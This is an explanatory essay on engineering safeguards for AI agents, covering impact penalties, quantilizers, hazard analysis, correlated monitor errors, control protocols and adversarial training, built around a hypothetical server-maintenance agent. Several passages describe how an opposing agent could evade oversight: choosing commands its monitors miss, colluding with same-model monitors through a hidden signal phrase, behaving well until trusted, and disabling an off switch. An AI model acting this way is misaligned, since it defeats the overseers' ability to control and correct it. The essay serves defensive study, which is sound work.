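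Either way, something has to identify which actions are irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, sort tools into those that only compute, those that read, those that make correctable changes and those that are destructive. Because they classify tools by consequence, sending an email counts as destructive. It only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients cannot unread it. Before taking a destructive action, an agent must propose it and wait for the user to agree.

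The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but these labels are hints that an agent may disregard. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools which found that the labels were common but too coarse to show what a call would do. When they trained small models to ask for confirmation, the models linked the habit to particular tool names and lost much of it with unfamiliar tools. Putting the labels in the tools' descriptions helped only a little. This is another reason to have separate software enforce the rule.

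### A penalty tested on language-model agents

At least one descendant of attainable utility preservation has been through a test with language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with reviewers, which can be weaker AI models. The agent proposes several actions, one of them a cautious default, and the system picks the action with the highest score:

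> score = usefulness − λ × sum over reviewers of |rating of the action − rating of the default|

Instead of guessing the weight λ, the designer chooses an acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and the system raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after each harmless one. With a target of 5% and the step size in Overman and Bayati's main experiment, λ rises by 0.285 after a bad outcome and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. These changes cancel out when there are 19 harmless outcomes for every bad one, a rate of 5%. Overman and Bayati proved that if the default is always safe and the reviewers can tell the other actions from it, the long-run rate cannot exceed the target, even if the situations the agent faces are chosen to be as difficult as possible.

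The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough fix for each problem, and half the time they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the fixes. Always choosing the thorough fix solved 29.0% of the problems but let through a flaw 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the minimal fix solved 12.0% and let through no flaws. With a 5% target, the system solved 14.3% and let through a flaw 5.0% of the time.

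The method controlled the rate impressively well, but the reviewers seem to have contributed little. A company that chose the thorough fix at random 9% of the time, and the minimal one otherwise, would also let through a flaw about 5% of the time. It would solve about 13.5% of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method did. The method did better in a text-based adventure game, where the agent chose among actions with known ethical violations. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent's reward stayed about the same.

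The method also depends on finding out what went wrong. In the software experiment, the system learned after each choice whether the fix contained a flaw, which was possible because the researchers had planted the flaws. A real company might not find a well-hidden flaw for years. For the server company, adjusting the weight after losing the records would be too late. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not much use against very rare catastrophes.

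### How an agent can get around a penalty

The proposal that impact limits suit indifferent agents assumes that the agent is really trying to maximise a reward that includes the penalty. An opponent that only pretends to have this objective has no reason to respect the penalty once it thinks it can escape the consequences of ignoring it.

But an agent can defeat a penalty without being an opponent. The penalty is a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The agent that returned the vase to the conveyor belt was a very simple learning program, yet it found an unintended way to reduce its penalty. A more capable agent would have more options. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared futures only nine steps ahead, so damage on the tenth step would not have been penalized. A maintenance agent under the same rule could meet its target without penalty by scheduling the archive for deletion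 next week.

A penalty can remove one of the reasons an indifferent agent might become an opponent. Turner and colleagues tested this with an agent that would be shut down within two steps unless it disabled its off switch. An agent using relative reachability disabled the switch, because that method penalises only losses of ability and staying on is a gain. An agent using the planning version of attainable utility preservation, which also penalises gains, did not.

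This protection was fragile. A simpler version compared only the next step, when the agent would still be running whatever it did. If the only auxiliary goal is staying on and the discount is the standard 0.996, this version gives disabling the switch a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would give 250. Agents using the simpler version disabled the switch unless the penalty was so heavy that they would never finish a task.

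Overman and Bayati's experiment is also partial evidence against the claim that these methods work only on indifferent agents, since their agent was trying to plant flaws. The penalty worked because separate software chose among the agent's proposals, so the agent could not ignore the penalty. Permissions and enforced confirmation likewise restrict an agent whatever it wants. But Overman and Bayati's agent did not learn from the reviewers' ratings or adapt to them, as a real opponent might.

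### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard an agent optimises, so the designer does not have to measure side effects. It starts from a trusted way of choosing actions at random, such as copying what a randomly chosen engineer would do. It then ranks those actions by their score on the objective, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random.

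No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted choice. It follows that, for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of:

> expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted choice

Suppose the trusted choice for the maintenance agent is to pick uniformly at random from the 100,000 methods, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the worst case, all five destructive methods are among the highest scoring. The table shows what happens over a month of 10,000 jobs.

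| Method of choosing | Average score | Expected disasters a month in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted choice alone (*q* = 1) | 50 | 0.5 |
| Top half (*q* = 0.5) | 75 | 1 |
| Top tenth (*q* = 0.1) | 95 | 5 |
| Top hundredth (*q* = 0.01) | 99.5 | 50 |
| Always the highest score | 100 | 10,000 |

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring method could be disastrous on every job, while the quantilizer gets most of the benefit at much lower risk. But 50 disasters a month is still far too many, and even the cautious settings are riskier than the trusted choice alone. As Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point out, a quantilizer will sometimes take harmful actions. The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a long job separately. With *q* = 0.5, a harmful sequence of 20 steps could become about a million times as likely.

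The bound combines average-case and worst-case engineering. It takes an average over the trusted choice and the worst case over the scores, so it does not matter why a destructive method ranks highly. The table would be the same if an opponent had rigged the scores to put all five destructive methods at the top. To make the bound fail, the opponent would have to influence the random draw or the trusted choice.

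*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Picking at random is very likely safe, but searching hard for an apple with some special property might select the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, a serious difficulty for any job that people have not already done safely many times. The designer must also choose *q*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies a similar agent with a fixed cutoff, leaves open how the agent could adjust the cutoff itself.

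Shah and colleagues do not expect limits on the amount of optimisation to be worthwhile, because they weaken all of an agent's planning, including useful planning. They describe a narrower alternative, in which training ignores the consequences of an action beyond a short horizon. The agent then has no incentive to learn elaborate schemes that bring benefits only later, and it keeps its full ability on short tasks. A short horizon would not stop the agent from deleting the archive, because that takes only a single command.

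## Reliability engineering and redundancy

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing assume that some part of a system will eventually fail, and try to design the rest so that one failure does little harm. They developed their methods mainly to deal with accidents. The server company could use most of them on an indifferent maintenance agent, but several work much less well if the agent is an opponent.

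### Hazard analysis

Analysts draw a *fault tree* by starting with a loss and working back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The server company loses records if the agent sends a destructive command and the monitor fails to stop it. Both must happen, so the analysts multiply the rate of destructive commands by the probability that the monitor fails. The monitor fails if it misses the command or is out of service, and either is enough, so they add those two probabilities. Suppose the indifferent agent sends 0.5 destructive commands a month, and the monitor misses 10% of them and is out of service 1% of the time. The company should then expect about 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 losses a month, or one every 18 months. An *event tree* starts with a first failure and works forward to everything it could lead to.

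In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) object that both methods trace accidents to failed parts, so they can overlook dangers that arise when working parts interact badly. The methods also assume that an identifiable event sets off the accident, which may not be true if a company loses control of its AI gradually.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which builds on the work of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to each part and what information comes back. Last, they ask how each order could be unsafe and what could cause that.

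An order, such as one to stop the maintenance agent, can be unsafe in four ways. Staff might fail to give it while the agent is deleting the archive. They might give it when the agent is halfway through moving a database, leaving two incomplete copies. They might give it too late. Or they might lift it too soon and let the agent restart before anyone knows what went wrong.

Staff may make these mistakes because they misunderstand the state of the servers. Suppose their screen shows only the title of each job, and the agent deletes the archive during a job called "free disk space". Staff see nothing unusual and do not stop it, even though the screen and the stop button both work as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AI in general, that a system can operate exactly as its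 developers trained it and still create a hazard.

It is less clear how well the approach carries over to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses whether the approach's tools need to change for systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written procedures. It also warns that the more detailed the analysis is, the more readily people may assume that a system that has passed it is safe.

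### Applying STPA to a frontier AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that a fictional AI company uses internally. The company's safeguards, based largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, include automated monitors, human review of new code, and limits on which commands the agent can run without approval.

STPA showed that an order to stop the agent could come too late. Some safeguards block risky commands immediately, but much of the monitoring happens after the agent finishes a session, and about 30 minutes may pass before a person reviews a flagged case. The agent at PocketOS deleted the firm's database in nine seconds. A monitor could flag every destructive command and still prevent none of the damage, so testing how many it flags is not enough.

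Another method is to look for gaps in published safety plans. This search identified who can authorise temporary use of a new model before its audit is complete, but not who can pause a model already in use. Companies may well have given someone this job without saying so publicly.

The third method examines how ordinary work can weaken safeguards even when nothing breaks. In the fictional company, the same group sets the agent's permissions, the monitor's alarm thresholds and the rules for code review. Under pressure to work faster, it might grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never catch anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken all the safeguards. A model upgrade could have a similar effect immediately, because staff chose the monitor's settings for the previous model. Human review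 may also depend on the agent, because if its explanation arrives with its code, even a careful reviewer may check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently.

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company's records, so they could not confirm that any of this happens. They acknowledge that other analysts might have identified different hazards, and that a language model generated many of the candidate scenarios. The third method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that adapts to evade the monitor. But the delay in stopping an agent would matter at least as much with an opponent, which could choose to act when the delay was longest.

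### Margins, staged release and near misses

A *safety margin* is the gap between what a system can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. If staff usually notice a wrongly deleted file within a week, keeping deleted files for 30 days leaves a margin of 23 days for unusual cases. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the nuclear industry estimates how often accidents will happen, but it also analyses a limited set of accidents without using probabilities, to ensure plants have a baseline of protection. It then relies on several kinds of protection, such as a containment building, emergency cooling pumps and trained operators. The industry therefore combines average-case and worst-case engineering.

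With a *staged release*, a company gives a new version a small share of the work first. Suppose a new version of the maintenance agent destroys records on 1 job in 100. The company should expect about 100 disasters in a month if the new version does all 10,000 jobs, but only about one if it does 1% of them. Staged release is much less useful for rare failures. If the agent fails on 5 jobs in 100,000, the first 100 jobs have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem. An opponent could also defeat staged release by behaving well until the company trusted it with all the servers.

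Safety-critical industries also learn from near misses. Aviation has an anonymous, structured reporting system, and Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends a comparable one for AI agents. In the server example, a monitor that catches 90% of the indifferent agent's destructive commands blocks nine for every one it misses, so staff who investigate each blocked command will usually have some warning before they lose any records. But an opponent that knows the monitor's gaps will send only commands the monitor misses, so it may cause a disaster with no near misses first.

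### Measuring an agent's reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical industries and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Success or failure; kinds of action; order of actions; time and money used |
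| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Whether confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher on successes; a score that combines both |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules; how serious the violations are |

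Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted each task five times.

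Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their success rate. But models still often failed on tasks they had solved in another run, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

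On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison may understate progress. The score for consistent success or failure is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on this metric, higher than ten of the others. A weak agent can therefore start with a high score and have little room to improve. The overall figure also leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

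The newest models in the tracker include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker does not cover later models such as Claude Opus 5, but a more recent test suggests that consistency is still a problem. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often a model gets an easy question right on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%.

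Consistency matters because agents do the same kinds of work repeatedly. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Another agent might also succeed 90% of the time, but always succeed on nine of ten equally common kinds of job and always fail on the tenth. A company can give the tenth kind to a person and rely on this agent for the rest. It cannot do this with the first agent, because any job might fail.

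Princeton University's submission estimates that agents working without human review in high-stakes settings will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. The maintenance agent would fail on ten jobs a month at the lower rate and one job every ten months at the higher rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. They think it is unrealistic to extend the reliability trend in a straight line, which would bring agents to full reliability in about three years.

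Good reliability scores would be weak evidence that an agent is not an opponent. Rabanser and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, and they note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's.

### Redundancy and shared causes

If one monitor misses too many destructive commands, the company can add a second. Suppose each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But the two may have a *common-cause failure*, in which both miss a command for the same reason, perhaps because neither can read scripts above a certain length.

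Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of destructive commands, and a fifth of those misses have a cause that makes both monitors fail. Then 2% of destructive commands get past both monitors for that reason. Each monitor misses another 8% for independent reasons, and these misses coincide on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of commands. In total, about 2.6% of destructive commands get past both monitors.

| Number of monitors | Commands that all miss, if misses are independent | Commands that all miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
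|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Adding monitors of this kind can never bring the figure below 2%. With a hundred of them, the indifferent agent would still destroy records about once every eight years, compared with once every 17 years with two independent monitors. A company with two monitors would gain much more by removing the shared cause, which would lower the figure to 0.64%, than by adding a third monitor.

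A shared cause of failure may be hard to remove if the monitors are language models, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

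Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Experiments in which models act as judges are closer to a monitor's job. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli used a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a panel of *k* judges is worth:

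> effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. People also disagreed about many of these items, but the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

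More capable judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

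A weaker but different model might be a better second check than another strong one. In the same experiment, small open-weight models were wrong on about a third of the items, but their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strongest models. On these figures, a strong judge and a weak one would both be wrong on just under 4% of items, less often than two strong judges would be. But they would disagree on about 35% of items, compared with 6% for two strong judges, and a person might have to settle each disagreement.

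None of these experiments tested monitors that look for destructive commands, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for such monitors. The server company would need to measure it by giving both monitors the same commands, including some known to be destructive, and counting how often both miss the same destructive command.

### When the checks may lie

The monitors discussed so far fail only by overlooking things, but a monitor might also give false reports. Computer scientists distinguish *crash faults*, in which a machine simply stops, from *Byzantine faults*, in which it may do anything, including sending different false messages to different machines. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors.

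Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander's order was to retreat. Either the commander is a traitor who sent different orders, or the second lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant would receive the same messages in both cases, so he cannot know whom to believe.

In standard agreement protocols, a group that must tolerate *f* faulty machines needs 2*f* + 1 members if the faulty ones only stop, but 3*f* + 1 if they may send false messages. To tolerate one faulty machine, the group needs three members in the first case and four in the second. A group of three has to act once two members agree, because the third may have stopped. Any two pairs share at least one member, and that member will not confirm a second decision that conflicts with the first. But if the shared member sends false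 messages, it can confirm both. A group of four can wait until three members agree. Any two sets of three share at least two members, and only one of those can be faulty, so the other prevents conflicting decisions.

These protocols work even if the *f* liars coordinate perfectly, but it is hard to know that there are no more than *f* of them. If a company runs four copies of one model as monitors, and flawed training has given that model a hidden aim, all four copies may have it. The flawed training is then a common cause of failure, and the guarantee of a protocol that tolerates one liar no longer holds.

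The server company could have a simple program collect its monitors' verdicts and block any command that at least one monitor flags. One honest monitor would then be enough to stop a dangerous command, provided it noticed the danger. A dishonest monitor could still raise so many false alarms that staff began to ignore them.

Even if both monitors are honest, an opponent will look for one of the 2.6% of destructive commands that get past both. If the agent and the monitors are copies of the same model, the agent may be able to predict what the monitors will overlook by considering what it would overlook itself.

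If one of the two monitors cooperates with the agent, it approves every destructive command, so the other monitor's 10% miss rate becomes the miss rate for the pair. If both cooperate, every destructive command gets through. The monitors and the agent may be able to cooperate without communicating openly. For example, the agent could include a harmless-looking phrase in a command, and monitors built on the same model might recognise it as a signal. One of the practices that Carlucci and colleagues compiled from public sources is to treat collusion between an agent and its monitor as a risk, because the two models are so similar.

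The company's measurements might not reveal the collusion. If the monitors withheld flags only for commands that carried the signal, they would still flag ordinary accidents and the destructive commands that engineers planted as a test. The engineers would measure a joint miss rate of 2.6%, even though every command with the signal got through.

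## Security defences against an AI that models its overseers

If an agent may be colluding with its monitors, a company has little reason to trust its own measurements. Security engineers therefore assume that the agent is an opponent and ask how much harm it could do. Treating the AI as an untrusted insider, as Google DeepMind does, leads to the same question. Shah and colleagues treat this approach as a second line of defence, in case training fails to give the AI the right aims.

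### Planning for an untrusted insider

The engineers begin with a threat model. For the maintenance agent, they might write that it wants the records destroyed, that it knows roughly what the monitor looks for but not which jobs staff will review, and that it can run any command its account allows. They should be able to defend each statement. If the monitor's code is on a server the agent maintains, for instance, they should assume the agent has read it.

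Defenders then decide which abilities to assume the opponent has, and it is safer to assume too many than too few. Shah and colleagues note that AI systems are getting better at cyberattacks, and that one had already found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. They expect that AI systems will eventually be able to escape from ordinary *sandboxes*, isolated environments for running untrusted programs, because sandboxes rely on so much code that some of it is bound to be flawed. They suggest cutting the AI off from everything except one narrow interface, then proving that the small amount of code still exposed to it is correct.

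The third step is to apply least privilege, which means removing access that the agent does not need. Companies can restrict an AI more tightly than a human employee because the AI can do a narrower job. In DeepMind's example, a coding agent might be allowed to read the whole internet but write only to a short list of sites, a restriction that would be impractical for a human programmer.

Defenders must then monitor what the agent does with its remaining access. Examining every command closely would take too many resources, so Shah and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a lightweight monitor screens everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable, resource-intensive one. The monitors may also read the agent's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and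 outputs, although the written reasoning may not match what the model is computing. A *control protocol* is a set of rules that combines monitors with responses, such as blocking or auditing an action, to limit harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it.

Finally, a red team attacks the whole arrangement. In a *control evaluation*, the team trains or instructs the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real harm, then records how often it succeeds. The result depends on the team's skill, but not on whether the real agent is honest. A company that cannot tell whether its agent is honest can therefore still estimate how much damage an opponent of that ability could do.

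### Scoring a monitor against an opponent

Suppose destructive commands come in ten kinds, all equally common in the company's tests. Monitor A catches every command of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so its average detection rate is 90%. Monitor B catches 70% of each kind. Monitor A is better at catching the mistakes of an indifferent agent, if they are spread evenly across the ten kinds. But an opponent that knows the monitors' weaknesses will always get past A by using the tenth kind, while B will still catch it 70% of the time.

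Researchers often score monitors by *AUROC*, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful action a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. This is also an average, and it covers every threshold at which the monitor could raise an alarm, including many that would produce more alarms than staff could check. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends setting a budget for false alarms and choosing the threshold that catches the most within it. If the agent may be an opponent, the company should also replace the average detection rate with the rate for the kind of attack the monitor handles worst:

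> choose the threshold *t* that maximises: the minimum, over all kinds of attack *k*, of the detection rate for *k* at *t*
>
> subject to: false alarm rate at *t* ≤ budget

A monitor may have no usable threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier research in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags anything will flag more runs than people can review, however well the monitor ranks the rest.

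The minimum in the formula covers only the kinds of attack somebody has tested. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten models that screen for harmful requests on 1,445 prompts. The model with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into its training data. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points on the new prompts. A company that chose its monitor by overall accuracy would therefore have made the wrong choice for defending against new kinds of attack.

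New prompts still test a defence less severely than an attacker who studies it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks, once they could tailor their attacks to the defence. The monitor's score should therefore come from a red team that knows how the monitor works and can adjust its attacks after each failure.

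### The price of watching

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed this for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Under reasonable assumptions, the main limit on such a system is its false alarm rate.

Suppose the opposing agent does 10,000 jobs a month and makes one attempt among them. The monitor catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs. Each month, staff will receive about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. At 15 minutes per alarm, investigating them will take about 25 hours a month. If the agent makes only one attempt a year, staff will investigate about 1,300 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real at one attempt a month, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless jobs.

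A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many more false alarms than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for agents that an outsider has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, it would raise about 250. The detectors also flagged harmless runs more often when those runs resembled attacks, so a company whose ordinary work looks suspicious should expect more false alarms.

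The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate when a monitor looks for accidental failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the runs in the test were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates, and advises setting the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle.

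More alerts can make the company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who overlooks dangerous actions more often as the number of alerts grows, though it did not test this on people. For example, a strict threshold might flag 80% of attempts and produce few enough alerts that staff recognise 95% of the real ones, so that 76% of attempts are caught overall. A looser threshold might flag 95% of attempts but produce so many alerts that staff recognise only half of the real ones, so that only 47.5% are caught.

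The burden of monitoring also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag about 5% of an agent's individual calls. Sending each flagged call to a reviewer would create a modest workload. But 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, so a company that stopped the agent at the first flag would interrupt most episodes. Stopping only when two different detectors agree would interrupt fewer, but could miss attacks that only one of them flags.

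Stopping the agent is not always safe. Shah and colleagues observe that if a monitor stops a self-driving car's AI from steering into a wall, something else still has to steer. A company can switch to a weaker but more trusted system, if that system can do the job. They recommend regular drills with the fallback, partly so that an AI cannot make itself indispensable. They also list other drawbacks, including the use of computing power, delay and loss of privacy.

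Removing access makes monitoring easier. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 monthly jobs need an account that can alter the records, and other software blocks the rest from making such changes. The monitor can then concentrate on those 100 jobs. With the same 1% false alarm rate, staff would get about one false alarm a month. If the agent made one attempt a month, nearly half of all alarms would be real.

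### Deterrence

An opponent that expects its overseers to catch it may decide not to act. Shah and colleagues include logging and auditing among the ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks by an AI. One way an audit could prevent an attack is by deterring it, and a simple calculation shows how much auditing that might take.

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the AI, detection costs it 9, and the chance of detection is *d*. An attempt is then worth:

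> (1 − *d*) × 1 − *d* × 9 = 1 − 10*d*

This is negative whenever *d* is above 10%, so the AI does better by behaving. The company needs to audit just over a tenth of the jobs, chosen at random, if audits always detect sabotage, and just over a fifth if they detect it only half the time.

Audits do much less about an indifferent agent than about an opponent, so in this case the opponent is easier to handle. Auditing a tenth of the work finds only a tenth of honest errors, and the agent keeps making them at the same rate because it ignores the audits. With 0.5 disasters a month, the audits would find one about every 20 months, after the records had gone.

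However, the calculation depends on strong assumptions about what the AI wants. The AI has to lose something if it is detected, perhaps because the company would take it out of service and it would miss later opportunities. If the company is about to replace it anyway, it might lose only 0.1, and the chance of detection would have to be above 91% to deter it. An AI that cared only about destroying the records would have no reason to fear an audit after they were gone, so only a check that could stop the damage in time would matter to it.

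Deterrence depends on the AI's beliefs as much as its aims. If the AI thinks the chance of detection is 5%, it will make the attempt even if the true chance is 30%. The company may therefore do best to tell the agent truthfully how much of its work staff will audit, but keep secret which jobs. Deterrence also requires the AI to weigh gains against losses fairly consistently, and nobody has established that current models do this in the way the formula assumes.

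Even if audits deter the agent, it is still the company's opponent. It would build up a clean record, which might persuade managers to cut the audits, and the attempt would then become worthwhile.

### Training against the worst inputs

Developers would rather have an AI that doesn't need deterring, but ordinary training mostly improves behaviour on common inputs, so a model may still fail badly on rare ones. DeepMind (2019) made this point about machine learning in general. It noted that testing a model on data kept separate from its training data, as is usual, shows only average performance, and described adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to improve the worst case.

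In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar programme for preventing catastrophic failures in powerful AI, using three techniques. One was *adversarial training*, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and the developers train the model on those inputs. Another was to prove that no such input exists, and the third was to look inside the model for conditions under which it would behave badly. Christiano thought the difficulty of improving worst-case behaviour was one of the most likely reasons that alignment might turn out to be impossible with existing methods, but he saw no decisive obstacle.

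He also explained why the search might never finish. If the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds to find, the 20th would take about 12 days and the 40th nearly 35,000 years. A widely used AI could therefore still fail in ways its developers had no practical way to find.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested adversarial training on a project Christiano had suggested. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers treated a missed injury as if it were a catastrophe. Contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier, at first by hand and later with a tool that suggested wording changes. Another language model paraphrased some of these examples. The researchers then retrained the classifier on all of them.

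| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to fool the classifier, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text wrongly rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

An ordinary test would have shown no benefit from the training, because the classifier missed two injuries both before and after. The benefit appeared only when people tried to make the classifier fail, and it was modest, since a contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour to succeed. The remaining failures tended to be less blatant, although the researchers could find worse ones than the contractors did.

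The low miss rate in ordinary text came largely from a very cautious threshold. This did little harm in the experiment, because the story generator could try again after a rejection, and human raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones. But a monitor that wrongly rejected a quarter of about 10,000 harmless maintenance jobs a month would block about 2,500 of them. Ziegler and colleagues also used a small classifier, and expected a larger one to do substantially better but still fail sometimes.

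Greater ability alone does not seem to make a system robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacking program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of their games. FAR.AI concluded that any plan in which one AI checks another must allow for weaknesses in the checker. It gave researchers only a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world.

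More recent evidence is mixed. The 40-fold rise in the time AISI's red team needed to break a model's safeguards came from comparing two systems' defences against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found much less progress elsewhere, and almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. The effort companies put into defences seemed to matter much more. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found that some vulnerability persists whenever attackers can adapt, and that adversarial training can fit a model too closely to the attacks it has seen. It concludes that current techniques can offer only limited robustness against strong opponents.

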